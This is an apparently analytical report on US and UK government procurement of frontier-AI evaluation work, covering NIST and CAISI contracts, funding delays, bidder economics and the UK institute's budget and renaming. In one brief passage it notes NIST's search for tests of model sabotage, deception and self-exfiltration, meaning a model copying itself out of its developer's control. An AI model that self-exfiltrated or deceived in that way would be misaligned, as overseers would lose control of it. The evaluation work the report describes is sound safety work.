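In the fall of 2024, NIST began looking for suppliers of test questions, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help from a model) and human uplift studies, in which non-experts attempt difficult laboratory procedures with and without AI. The studies would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Suppliers needed experience in testing frontier models for chemical or biological risks, and NIST would not count experience in assessing AI products for hospitals or drug companies. Few organizations could have met that condition at the time.

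It took 338 days to get from the end of this market research to the first known order.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of market research to advance notice | Nov 13, 2024 – Apr 2, 2025 | 140 |
| Advance notice to bid documents | Apr 2 – Apr 22 | 20 |
| Bid documents to final deadline | Apr 22 – June 17 | 56 |
| Final deadline to ordering agreements | June 17 – Aug 14 | 58 |
| Agreements to SecureBio's order | Aug 14 – Oct 17 | 64 |

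The first stage was the longest, and a late budget could explain part of its length. NIST was under a continuing resolution (CR) for 122 of the 140 days, and it posted the advance notice 18 days after President Trump signed the full-year law. But a CR doesn't stop an agency from preparing a competition, and NIST published another notice about AI tests on March 5, while the CR was still in force.

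The change of administration is at least as good an explanation. In its 2024 notice, NIST had justified the tests by citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. By April, NIST no longer cited that order, so the justification, at least, had been rewritten. NIST's staff had learned of the planned dismissals in February. Any of this could have delayed the project by weeks, as could the ordinary work of turning a list of topics into a contract. The dates alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

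The April 2 posting was only an advance notice, and NIST expected to publish the bid documents about seven days later. It published them on April 22, one day before the original deadline, and then moved the deadline to May 9. NIST amended the documents three times to answer questions. On May 29, in a fourth amendment, it revised the work description and the instructions to bidders, named a new primary contact and set the final deadline of June 17.

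NIST described the first three amendments only as answers to questions, so the May 9 deadline had apparently passed before it issued the fourth. Companies that met the deadline may have had to rewrite finished bids.

Late and changing documents were the immediate cause of this delay, not a shortage of money. Congress had passed the full-year funding law before the competition opened, and ordering agreements commit no money anyway. It is less clear why NIST changed the documents. A new contact might have wanted different instructions, or bidders' questions might have exposed problems with the original description. The last amendment also came shortly before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, so officials may have been adjusting the work to its new mission. The switch of contacts is the only mid-competition staff change recorded in NIST's notices, and NIST gave no reason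 for it.

### The warning about approvals

NIST also warned bidders that it might cancel if it didn't get approval from both its own officials and the Commerce Department, which it needed before making any award. The warning stemmed from Executive Order 14222, issued in February 2025 as part of the Department of Government Efficiency's campaign to cut spending.

The notice still carried the same warning on May 29, at least five weeks after NIST published the bid documents. Either NIST had not completed its approvals or it had not updated the text. A company deciding in early June whether to finish its bid had to consider that officials might reject the whole purchase after the competition ended.

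The approvals probably delayed the awards by much less than the warning might suggest. NIST chose to run the competition without waiting for them, so they could hold up only the final step. That step took 58 days after bidding closed, which is the most the approvals could have added. NIST also had to read and compare the bids and prepare five agreements in that time, so it might have needed most of the 58 days even without an extra approval.

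Lutnick reportedly reviewed some of his department's contracts himself in 2025. The warning mentioned Commerce approvals, so officials above NIST could have delayed this purchase, but NIST didn't name anyone whose consent it needed. Any claim that Lutnick reviewed these agreements would be a guess, and if he did, neither he nor his staff blocked them.

### What the August agreements were worth

The five ordering agreements of August 14, 2025 gave the winners no right to any money. The first period runs from August 18, 2025 to August 17, 2026, and NIST has four optional one-year extensions, which would take the agreements to August 2030 if it uses them all.

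It is unclear whether the $3 million ceiling applies to each of the five winners or to all of them together. Federal Compass lists it against SecureBio's agreement alone, which suggests that each winner has its own limit and that the total is $15 million. But NIST announced all five agreements together and gave one "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3 million, which could mean that the winners share it. Over five years, a shared ceiling would allow orders averaging $600,000 a year across all five organizations. A company that hired staff on the assumption that it had its own $3 million ceiling could receive much less work than it expected.

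Signature Science (2025), one of the winners, wrote that the institute would use the agreement "to issue and award task orders under a $3M ceiling." The company, a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute, had offered AI safety services since 2023 and planned to work from Austin and Charlottesville. It published its announcement on October 21, 2025, more than two months after the agreements, but named no task order of its own, so it probably had no work to perform yet.

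SecureBio is the only one of the five known to have received an order. The others may have received orders since then, or they may have competed for this one and lost, which would be normal under ordering agreements. NIST may also have bought only one piece of work that autumn. The agreements' first period has ended, and it is unclear whether NIST extended them.

### SecureBio's order during the shutdown

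Federal Compass dates SecureBio's $331,800 order to October 17, 2025, 17 days into that autumn's funding lapse. Someone at the agency still had the legal authority to commit money and permission to work.

NIST seems to have issued the order after October 1. Federal award numbers include the fiscal year in which the agency assigns them, and this one has "26", while the August agreements and Analygence's order have "25". The effective date alone would not show this, because NIST could have signed in September for a start in October, which would have committed the money before the shutdown. The order number also ends in 0001, so this may have been the first order of the fiscal year for that part of the buying office.

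The order's number identifies the year of the order but not which year's money paid for it. Carried-over money is the most likely source. NIST's AI program had $12.8 million of its FY2025 money uncommitted at the end of September, about 38 times the value of this order. The transfer from the Technology Modernization Fund is another possible source. Even the account code on a payment record might not show the year, since the research account's no-year code stays the same every year.

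This order is the best evidence that a shutdown doesn't automatically stop new evaluation work. NIST took 64 days to place it, but each order needs its own description, competition and approvals, so there is no reason to assume the lapse caused much of the wait. The lapse could have delayed orders for the other four winners, but no planned orders for them are known.

### The cyber tests and Analygence's order

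NIST's market research on cyber tests, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Cyber Capabilities of AI Models* (CAW-AISI-0002), closed on January 31, 2025. NIST asked about seven kinds of work, including benchmarks based on realistic attacks, simulated networks in which a model could try to break in, and research on how criminals use AI. NIST also wanted individual tasks for models, with data on how long human experts take to complete them. These times make a score easier to interpret, since a task that takes a professional two days is more worrying for a model to complete than one that takes ten minutes.

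The result appears to be an order placed with Analygence, a small business in Fulton, Maryland. HigherGov (2025), a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the order as "development of evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models." It is worth up to $2,095,338 and runs from September 1, 2025 to August 31, 2026. About a quarter of the way through that term, NIST had committed $813,700, or 39 percent of the maximum.

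The database entry does not cite CAW-AISI-0002, but the wording is close, the buyer is the same and the timing fits. NIST also gave SecureBio's agreement and Analygence's order similar internal labels, OU00-25-NEW-053 and OU00-25-NEW-055. Labels this close suggest that NIST listed both as new needs in its FY2025 buying plans, probably for the same office. The order is therefore very likely a response to the need in the January notice, or at least to the part about evaluation tasks. NIST may have dropped the other kinds of work, bought them separately, or included them under a short title.

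NIST's notice invited answers from businesses of all sizes and mentioned a possible competition. NIST then placed the order under an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, and only small businesses that already held that contract could compete. Two of them bid. Anyone else following the notice would have seen no solicitation and could easily have concluded that NIST had canceled the project.

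According to HigherGov, NIST last changed the order's record on August 26, so the award was ready by then, 207 days after market research closed. A continuing resolution covered only the first 43 of those days. OMB may have needed more time to release the full-year money, but Congress had provided it more than five months before the award. Late appropriations were therefore a minor cause of the delay at most.

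Extra approvals could have mattered more, since the cost-cutting order covered contracts across the government. The cyber order and the agreements for chemical and biological tests came within 12 days of each other, although their market research had closed 79 days apart. This may be because officials approved a group of AI purchases at about the same time. The approaching end of the fiscal year could also explain the timing, although the pressure to spend by September is weaker for money that does not expire.

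The purchase took nearly seven months, even though NIST used an existing contract and didn't have to negotiate all the terms again. Some of that time probably went to ordinary work, such as deciding what a useful cyber task looks like and how to pay for it. NIST chose to pay by the hour, which suits work whose size is hard to predict but requires more supervision than a fixed-price contract.

The $1.28 million that NIST had not committed appears to be for optional work it could buy later, because HigherGov lists the award's current value as $813,700, the same as the amount committed. The smaller first commitment was probably a choice rather than a sign of budget trouble, since NIST's AI program had ten times the uncommitted amount left over at the end of September 2025. If the full $2.1 million was meant to cover a year of work at an even pace, the first $813,700 would have lasted until about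 January 20, 2026, well after the shutdown ended. It is unclear whether NIST bought the remaining work before the order's end date.

### Tests of AI research skills

On March 5, 2025, NIST (2025) asked which companies could test whether AI models can write software and do AI research. It also asked about tests for sabotage, deception and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. Companies had ten days, until Saturday, March 15, to send responses of up to 15 pages.

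OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* lists this notice as CAW-AIRD-25. It has no known solicitation or award. NIST may have dropped the idea, but the way it numbers notices makes that hard to confirm. All three early notices have numbers that begin with CAW, the initials of the contracting officer who handled them. When NIST moved from market research to a competition for chemical and biological tests, it used a different number and listed CAW-25-0001 as a related notice. A purchase that followed from CAW-AIRD-25 could also have a new number, and perhaps a different contracting officer, with no obvious link to the original.

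NIST's internal label for this project could be 054, which falls between the labels for the biological and cyber work. This is only a guess, because NIST may have used that number for something unrelated to AI.

New priorities are a more plausible explanation for the silence than a lack of appropriated money. The full-year funding law for FY2025 took effect the day the notice closed, and NIST's AI program ended the year with money left over. In June the administration told the institute to focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, a list that did not include testing a model's ability to do AI research. The project also fell in the first weeks of the new approval rules, when an official with little time might have preferred to advance two purchases that were further along.

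But NIST was still interested in the subject in September 2025, when it included software engineering and AI research and development in its search for a supplier of test datasets. It may have moved the March project into that larger purchase. However, the search also covered chemical, biological and cyber tests, which NIST had just arranged to buy elsewhere, so the overlap doesn't mean that NIST had failed to buy the March tests.

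### Test datasets

NIST published its dataset notice on September 23, 2025, eight days before the shutdown. Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets* (2025) reported that the agency might use one contractor or several. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) set deadlines of October 3 for questions and October 10 for responses, both of which fell during the shutdown.

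A lapse was more likely to disrupt this search than any of the other four. The contracting officer may have been on furlough when questions arrived, and NIST might then have had to extend the deadline or accept poorer information. But companies could still respond by email, and the same contracting division placed SecureBio's order a week after the deadline. There is no evidence that the lapse delayed the purchase.

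NIST also warned that it might publish any later solicitation on eBuy, a General Services Administration system where agencies request quotes from companies that hold certain federal contracts. The public can't follow competitions there as it can on the main federal contracting site, so NIST could have completed this purchase in early 2026 without an obvious public record. The lack of a visible solicitation is therefore weaker evidence of cancellation here than it would be for the chemical and biological tests, which NIST posted on the main site.

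### Model hosting

NIST made its clearest forecast of the five purchases for model hosting. It expected to request quotations by March 31, 2026 and award the contract by June 30, but neither step is known to have happened.

On March 10, the day responses were originally due, NIST issued a revised notice that added requirements and extended the deadline to March 16. The supplier would have to provide direct access to graphics processors and let CAISI send input to models without the usual chat formatting. It would also have to keep all equipment and data in the United States and meet federal security standards for sensitive information. A company that could offer cheap hosting for public models might not meet those conditions.

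These changes could have delayed the request for quotations by more than the two weeks NIST had left itself, but the agency kept the same forecast in the revised notice.

The funding delay probably did not prevent NIST from awarding the contract by the end of June, because OMB released the full-year funds on April 10, 81 days before the deadline. Restrictions on funding before then could have discouraged NIST from signing, but it had not planned to sign that early. If NIST missed the June date, the security requirements are a more convincing explanation than the late release of funds. A director appointed in April was soon replaced, which could also have slowed a decision, although no document connects the change to this purchase.

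The institute evidently had another way to run open-weight models in the meantime, since NIST reported that CAISI evaluated one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, before the hosting contract was due. It may have used its own computers, borrowed capacity from another agency or bought hosting under an existing contract. A delay would therefore have made evaluations slower or more expensive without necessarily stopping them. NIST may even have decided it no longer needed a new supplier.

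### Scale AI's 20 months

Scale and the institute announced their research agreement in February 2025, the month of the planned dismissals at NIST. Scale told FedScoop that the idea came from its early contact with the institute, and that it had asked which area of national security to start with. The government chose chemistry. Government specialists then helped set the benchmark's scope and question categories, while Scale organized the chemists who wrote and reviewed the questions.

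The result, DualChem, appeared on October 28, 2026. Earlier tests often asked models for obviously harmful help. DualChem's questions could come from a graduate student with a failed experiment or someone trying to make something dangerous, so refusing all of them would also block useful science. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported that more than 30 models averaged about 50 percent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 percent.

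Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32 percent without a model and 48 percent with one. The gain is substantial, but it doesn't show how much a model would help a complete beginner. The assisted participants did about as well as the average model alone, which suggests that they added little to the models' answers or didn't always know which answers to trust.

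The models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's danger also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. Scale sells this kind of testing and has an interest in finding that existing safeguards fall short, but a developer could check the result by running the same questions.

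The agreement remained in place through two renamings, several changes of director and a shutdown. These disruptions may not explain why the first benchmark took 20 months. Scale and the institute have not published an original target date, so there is no basis for calling it late. Writing and reviewing 600 expert questions takes time, as does running a study with human participants and testing more than 30 models. Even if the 2025 shutdown had stopped all of the institute's work on the project, it would account for only six weeks.

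Staff turnover could have caused more delay, because government specialists helped design the questions. If one of them left, Scale might have had to wait for a replacement to agree on the categories. The company has not reported any such problem. It told FedScoop that its discussions with the institute were going well, though a company hoping for more government work has an incentive to say so.

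Late appropriations mattered less here than they would have for a purchase, because Scale could keep its staff working without a funded order. Scale's chemistry benchmark also gives the institute some of what it sought from outside suppliers in 2024, at no contract price, though it does not cover biology. The institute has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Such agreements work only for organizations that can pay their staff some other way.

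## Did unstable funding keep evaluators from bidding?

No evaluator is known to have said publicly that unstable US funding kept it from bidding on AI testing work. Surveys of defense suppliers suggest that budget uncertainty makes government work less attractive, although suppliers complain more about slow procurement. A short list of bidders for AI testing work has simpler explanations. Few specialized evaluators exist, and only one of NIST's five known purchases is known to have been open to bids from all of them.

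### What would count as evidence

A company that decides not to bid leaves no public record of that decision, so a contracting officer who receives four bids can't tell whether eight companies would have bid if funding had been stable.

Bid counts could help show whether unstable funding kept evaluators from bidding, but only with a comparison, ideally to the same purchase under a stable budget. NIST described its competition for chemical and biological tests as a new requirement with no previous supplier, so there is no earlier round to compare. The public award records list the five winners but not the number of bids.

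The two bids for the cyber order are hard to interpret without knowing how many businesses could do the work, because only small businesses on an existing NIST contract could compete. Two bids would be a strong response from a pool of three capable businesses but a weak one from a pool of 20.

NIST probably has better evidence in its files. It knows which companies answered its market research on chemical and biological tests in 2024 and which of them later bid, and it could ask the others why they didn't. Some might blame the budget, but others might blame the changing bid documents or say they never planned to bid.

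Withdrawn bids would also be informative, but none are publicly known. The remaining evidence is evaluators' statements and supplier surveys. Evaluators that want government work have a reason not to criticize agencies publicly, while trade associations have a reason to complain on their members' behalf.

### When a bid stops being worthwhile

A calculation with assumed inputs shows how uncertainty could deter a company from bidding. Suppose a company spends $40,000 on a bid for a $2.1 million order, about the maximum value of the cyber order. It has a 30 percent chance of winning and would make a 10 percent profit, or $210,000, if it won. Its expected profit is $63,000 before the cost of the bid and $23,000 after.

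If c is the chance that the government cancels after the company has prepared its bid, the expected gain is $63,000 × (1 − c) − $40,000.

| Assumed chance of cancellation | Expected result of one bid |
|---|---|
| 0% | $23,000 gain |
| 20% | $10,400 gain |
| 40% | $2,200 loss |
| 60% | $14,800 loss |

The company breaks even when the chance of cancellation is about 37 percent. NIST isn't known to have canceled any of its five purchases, so the real risk may have been much lower. But companies bidding in 2025 could judge the risk only from NIST's warning that it might cancel, and a cautious manager could have guessed 40 percent.

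Even then, the expected loss is small, and it would disappear if a few competitors did not bid. With a 40 percent chance of cancellation, the company breaks even once its chance of winning rises from 30 percent to about 32 percent. Moderate uncertainty is therefore more likely to reduce the number of bidders than to leave NIST with none.

Bidding is riskier for small nonprofits than for large firms. A consulting firm that makes 20 such bids a year can expect to win three or four orders even if 40 percent of the purchases fall through. A nonprofit that can afford only one bid has an 82 percent chance of getting nothing for its $40,000. It may also have no bid specialists, so the scientists who would do the testing have to write the bid.

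Waiting can cost a small group more than the risk of cancellation does. If the nonprofit keeps two specialists free for the project at a combined cost of $1,000 a day, it will have spent the whole expected gain after 23 days. In the 2025 competition, the first known order came 122 days after the final deadline. A large firm can avoid most of this cost by giving its specialists other work.

Small orders are also riskier, because the cost of a bid doesn't fall in proportion to the order's size. On SecureBio's order, which Federal Compass lists at $331,800, a 10 percent profit would be about $33,000. That is less than the assumed cost of the bid, so the company would lose money even if it were certain to win. With a 30 percent chance of winning, it should spend no more than about $10,000 on the bid, or about $6,000 if there is also a 40 percent chance of cancellation. An ordering agreement helps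 if it leads to several orders, because the company can spread the cost of its first bid across them.

Evaluators can have reasons to bid besides profit. A first government contract can help an evaluator win the next one, and a nonprofit may accept a loss on work that serves its mission.

### Surveys of federal suppliers

The best-known figure comes from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group that asked its members in August 2020 what the government could do to help the defense industry most. NDIA's *Vital Signs 2021* (2021) reports that nearly 32 percent chose budget stability, while 35 percent chose a simpler acquisition process. NDIA polled more than 1,400 member companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Big Budgets and New Entrants, Industrial Base Gets a ‘C’*.

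A company could want a stable budget and still bid on every contract. NDIA came closer to measuring deterrence when it asked what would limit members' willingness or ability to devote more capacity to military production. Forty-eight percent called uncertain prospects of continuing business a moderate deterrent, and 41.5 percent said the same of government paperwork. But business can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the budget, such as a strong competitor or a change in military strategy.

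NDIA also reports that the number of new entrants receiving defense contracts fell from 12,000 in 2018 to 6,000 in 2019. The Defense Department had no continuing resolution (CR), or stopgap budget, in FY2019, so if CRs were the main barrier, the number should have risen.

*GAO's review of the impact of continuing resolutions falls short*, a 2021 opinion piece in The Hill co-written by a former acting Pentagon comptroller, argued that continuing resolutions were helping to drive small businesses out of the defense industry. It quoted the deputy defense secretary's warning that the department could lose another 15,000 suppliers in ten years, but the quoted warning did not attribute those losses to continuing resolutions.

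NDIA's later surveys also ranked procurement above budgets as a concern. In 2025, 64 percent of private-sector respondents named complex, slow procurement as a pressing issue, and 61 percent named federal budget processes (NDIA, 2025). The survey's 1,273 responses included some from government employees. In the next survey, described in March in *Vital Signs 2026* (Stewart, 2026), concern about budgets had fallen to 55 percent, while concern about procurement was at 66 percent. Concern about the burden and risk of complying with contract rules changed the most, rising from 23 to 50 percent.

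Surveys beyond the defense industry are less informative. Washington Technology's *WT Survey* (April 2025) found widespread concern about budget constraints and federal workforce cuts, with small businesses most affected, but only 52 readers responded. Accounting Today's *Government contractors impacted by Trump orders, DOGE cuts* covered a survey in which 77 percent of contractors said budget constraints affected how they managed resources, though some may have meant their own budgets rather than the government's. About 65 percent were still optimistic about the government market.

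After the 2025 shutdown, industry representatives said in Washington Technology's *Contractors face mounting uncertainty as shutdown aftermath lingers* (2025) that continuing resolutions made new projects hard to plan and launch, and that staff cuts made this worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Small Business Contracts Letter to Congress* that contractors are rarely "made whole" after a shutdown. The Chamber lobbies for business, but its argument is consistent with the calculation above, since a small supplier has less cash to cover an interruption.

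These surveys make it plausible that unstable budgets discourage some suppliers, but none of them counts companies that declined to bid for that reason. A nonprofit deciding whether to write 400 biology questions also faces a different choice from a weapons manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory.

### What AI evaluators say about government work

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, is the most useful source because it has received a funded order from NIST. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) listed the CAISI contract among the team's 2025 achievements. They didn't complain about US budgets, even though NIST placed the order during a shutdown.

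Evaluators did value steadier income. They described licensing tests to several AI companies as a "more durable model" and wrote that a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving allowed longer-term planning and hiring. NIST's ordering agreement gives an evaluator much less certainty for planning. SecureBio took the agreement anyway, and in February 2026 it announced a three-year project for the European Commission, which it called its second major government contract for such tests, after the one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

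METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It lists the UK institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, so it doesn't avoid government money on principle. It lists no US government contracts. NIST's March 2025 search for tests of AI research skills was close to METR's own work, but no public competition is known to have followed. So METR's absence from the list of US contractors doesn't show that it refused to bid.

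Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for a British government department and for AI companies, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025. The research group calls its partnerships with governments an important part of its mission.

Scale AI wants more government work. In May 2026, its *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* urged the government to choose the most dangerous areas and commission tests before a crisis. The company would benefit from such a program, but it made this appeal after more than a year of working with the institute, which suggests that the institute's disruptions had not put it off.

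The clearest concern about unstable government funding involves a different kind of body, one that would license and oversee evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it might be wise to protect such a body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. The paper does not report that evaluators turned down US contracts.

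### Other reasons to stay away

The supply of evaluators is small to begin with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that organizations specializing in outside assessments of the most advanced models were still few and new, and that all of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 public reports that developers issued with their models. Developers had done 68 percent of the evaluations internally, and the same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly. Even in a year without budget delays or reorganizations, NIST could run a well-funded competition and receive only a few strong bids.

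Paperwork is another likely obstacle. In a 2025 post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a procurement consultant complained that AI safety groups were "not applying" for European contracts worth millions of euros. The contracts went to ordinary consultants who knew the procedures, and the post advised groups with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. The consultant's company sells help with bids, so the post is partly an advertisement. Still, a US shutdown can't explain why AI safety groups weren't bidding for European contracts.

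The same example shows that small groups can overcome this problem. The post promoted a €9 million European tender for AI safety tests. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, led the group that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio and several other specialists joined as partners, so they didn't each have to prepare a whole bid.

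Defense suppliers often complain about security clearances, and NDIA's 2021 report described a clearance backlog that had improved but persisted. Clearances probably matter less at NIST, because its mission includes unclassified tests. They would be a bigger obstacle for an evaluator that wanted to work with classified threat information.

AI companies and government agencies compete for the same evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues wrote that the leading developers choose and pay for their own outside evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator with a waiting list of AI companies may not bid on a government contract even when the funding is secure.

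Evaluators that refuse company money also have to compete for staff. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI developers for talent. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He was talking about hiring government staff, but an outside evaluator also has to match those salaries, and a $331,800 order won't pay for many people.

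Concern about independence could make an evaluator more or less likely to bid. A group that won't take money from the companies it tests has fewer possible customers, which makes a government contract more attractive. But it may hesitate if it thinks officials could suppress its findings. An evaluator that stayed away for that reason would be reacting to politics, so passing a budget on time wouldn't persuade it to bid.

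### The organizations that bid in 2025

The best evidence that unstable funding did not keep many evaluators from bidding is that five organizations accepted agreements in August 2025 that guaranteed them no money. They had prepared bids despite NIST's cancellation warning, in a year of threatened dismissals and a change of mission.

Large organizations could bear the risk of unstable funding. Battelle and Deloitte have many other customers, and Signature Science belongs to a larger research institute. On October 21, three weeks into the shutdown, a Signature Science director called the agreement "a significant opportunity" to contribute to responsible AI development.

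SecureBio shows that a specialist nonprofit could bid too, but it wasn't a typical small group. Its AI team tripled in size during 2025, and its income from AI companies and grants would have partly offset the loss if NIST had canceled the contract. An evaluator with no other customers would have taken a much bigger risk by bidding. The award records can't show how many such evaluators considered it.

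## Did the UK institute's new name disrupt its outside work?

The new name probably did not disrupt the UK institute's outside work. The institute kept its chair, its department and most of its program when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it continued to commission outside work. There is no public sign that it canceled a contract or a grant call because of the change. The evidence is incomplete, though, because British departments often run competitions for this work among approved suppliers and may not announce the results for months.

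### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute also got a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

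The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work "won't change." The two statements are consistent only if bias had been a small part of that work. Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* considered the change a loss, arguing that the government had previously promised to use the institute to tackle a wider range of harms.

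Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter on February 24 that other programs in his department would deal with bias, including one that funded ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He had told the institute to test models wherever they came from, and he left open the possibility that models could be dangerous even without people misusing them. The institute was therefore still a customer for evaluators that studied loss of control, but those that measured discrimination had to look elsewhere in the department. There is no known case of the institute ending a bias contract early.

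### How British money arrives

The British government sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, but Parliament still has to approve the money each year through Supply Estimates. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates* explains that these generally carry out the plans from the spending review or a later budget. A supplier can therefore see a plan for the institute's funding years ahead, though Parliament hasn't yet authorized most of that money. NIST has no real equivalent to this multi-year plan.

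Parliament normally approves the full amount in July, more than three months into the financial year. Until then, departments spend from an advance called the Vote on Account. According to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), the advance is normally 45 percent of the amounts approved for the same services in the previous year. Departments can ask for more if, for example, an unusually large share of their contract payments falls due in the first few months.

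The advance goes to a whole department, so the institute has no separate legal share of it. A proportional share for 2026/27 would have been 45 percent of £66 million, or £29.7 million. That is almost half of the £60 million planned for the year, enough for about six months at an even rate of spending. By comparison, the current US continuing resolution (CR) provides less than 20 percent of a year's money in its first 72 days, and Congress then has to act again.

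The nearest British counterpart to the US ban on new starts is a restriction on new services. The Vote on Account pays for existing services, which HM Treasury's *Vote on Account for 2025-26* defines as those Parliament approved before March 31. A first contract with a new evaluator would normally count as part of an existing service, because the institute already pays for testing. Renaming the institute would not make its testing a new service either.

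The restriction would matter more if ministers wanted the institute to do something that needed a new law, such as licensing advanced models. The department could include money for licensing in the advance only if the licensing bill had passed its second reading, the first main debate and vote in the House of Commons. Even then, it couldn't spend that money until the bill became law. The advance can't pay for a new service whose only legal authority would be the annual spending act.

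The Treasury also has a Contingencies Fund, which makes repayable cash advances for urgent needs. The Treasury treats using the fund for a new service as particularly exceptional and does not accept administrative convenience as a reason, so an evaluator waiting for a routine contract could not expect help from it.

British rules on unspent money are stricter than NIST's. A department's authority from Parliament to spend money ends on March 31, so it can't automatically keep what is left, whereas NIST can do so with its research account. The Treasury allows some flexibility in planning, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) said it would move some research funding between years when projects ran late. But the department still needs Parliament's approval to spend that money in the new year. British officials therefore have a stronger reason than their NIST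 counterparts to finish a purchase before the year ends.

### A budget about eight times as large

DSIT allocated £66 million to the institute for 2025/26, the financial year that began 46 days after the renaming. The department described this as "continued investment", but its allocation tables have no figure for 2024/25, so they don't show whether the budget rose or fell.

The June 2025 spending review then gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's later plan divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, 9 percent less than in 2025/26, and inflation will reduce its value further. DSIT said the money was meant to maintain current operations, and no evidence links the lower figure to the name.

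In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year funding total, but gave no yearly breakdown.

The Associated Press story published by ABC News put the US institute's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is right if the British budget is the planned £60 million, or about $80 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used the same exchange rate to convert the extra £120 million to $161 million. If the US budget is instead the $11 million that NIST counts for FY2026, it is closer to one-seventh of the British budget.

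The ratio could soon change in either direction. If the £120 million adds £40 million a year for three years, the British budget will be about $134 million a year, or 13 times the US institute's $10 million. If Congress instead approves the President's request for about $28 million and the British figure stays at £60 million, the US institute will have about a third of the UK institute's budget. Both budgets also pay for staff and computing, so neither ratio measures how much the institutes spend on outside evaluators.

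### Contracts before and after the renaming

The table shows four of the UK institute's contracts, two from before the renaming and two from after it.

| Work | Supplier | Dates | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fund for outside evaluations | Smarter Society | Oct 21, 2024 – Mar 31, 2025 | £2.3 million |
| Modeling threats to AI safeguards | Faculty | Nov 11, 2024 – Mar 31, 2025 | £298,630 |
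| Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | Rethink Priorities UK | Signed July 1, 2025 | Up to £5 million |
| Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | RAND Europe | Jan 5 – July 6, 2026 | £348,959 |

The first contract was for administering a fund meant to "massively increase" the institute's supply of outside evaluations. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, a commercial listing, shows the same supplier and price as the official notice. DSIT bought the service as a call-off, an order placed with a company on an existing list of approved suppliers.

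The official notice, in Contracts Finder (2025), gives a possible value of up to £5.3 million but a contract value of £2.3 million. DSIT awarded the contract almost four months before the renaming. If the two sides had agreed on £2.3 million by the time of the award, the new name did not cause the £3 million difference. The larger figure may have been a high estimate or may have included optional work. But DSIT published the notice only on October 9, 2025, more than six months after the contract ended, so it could have entered a final amount lower than the one first agreed, which is hard to rule out without the contract itself.

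The end date was probably chosen because it was also the end of the financial year. The Faculty contract in BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) ended on the same day, and BidStats published that date in November 2024, three months before the renaming. Both contracts apparently ended when planned, although nothing public shows whether the institute would have extended them under its old name.

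The institute also bought chemistry and biology tests. According to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, the work includes writing test questions and grading guides, and providing human experts' answers to compare with a model's. It is unclear whether the award came before or after the renaming, but the new focus centered on weapons risks, so the institute had little reason to drop such work.

The largest of these contracts came four and a half months after the renaming. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), on Find Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, lists an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. DSIT's description of the institute's mission repeated the 2024 evaluation fund's wording about minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity," with "Security" in place of "Safety". For outside evaluators in this field, little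 changed except the institute's name.

Eighteen organizations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. We have no earlier competition for the same work to compare this with, so the renaming could have put some bidders off, but the institute still had plenty of choice. NIST, which drew on a much more restricted group of suppliers, received only two bids for its cyber tests.

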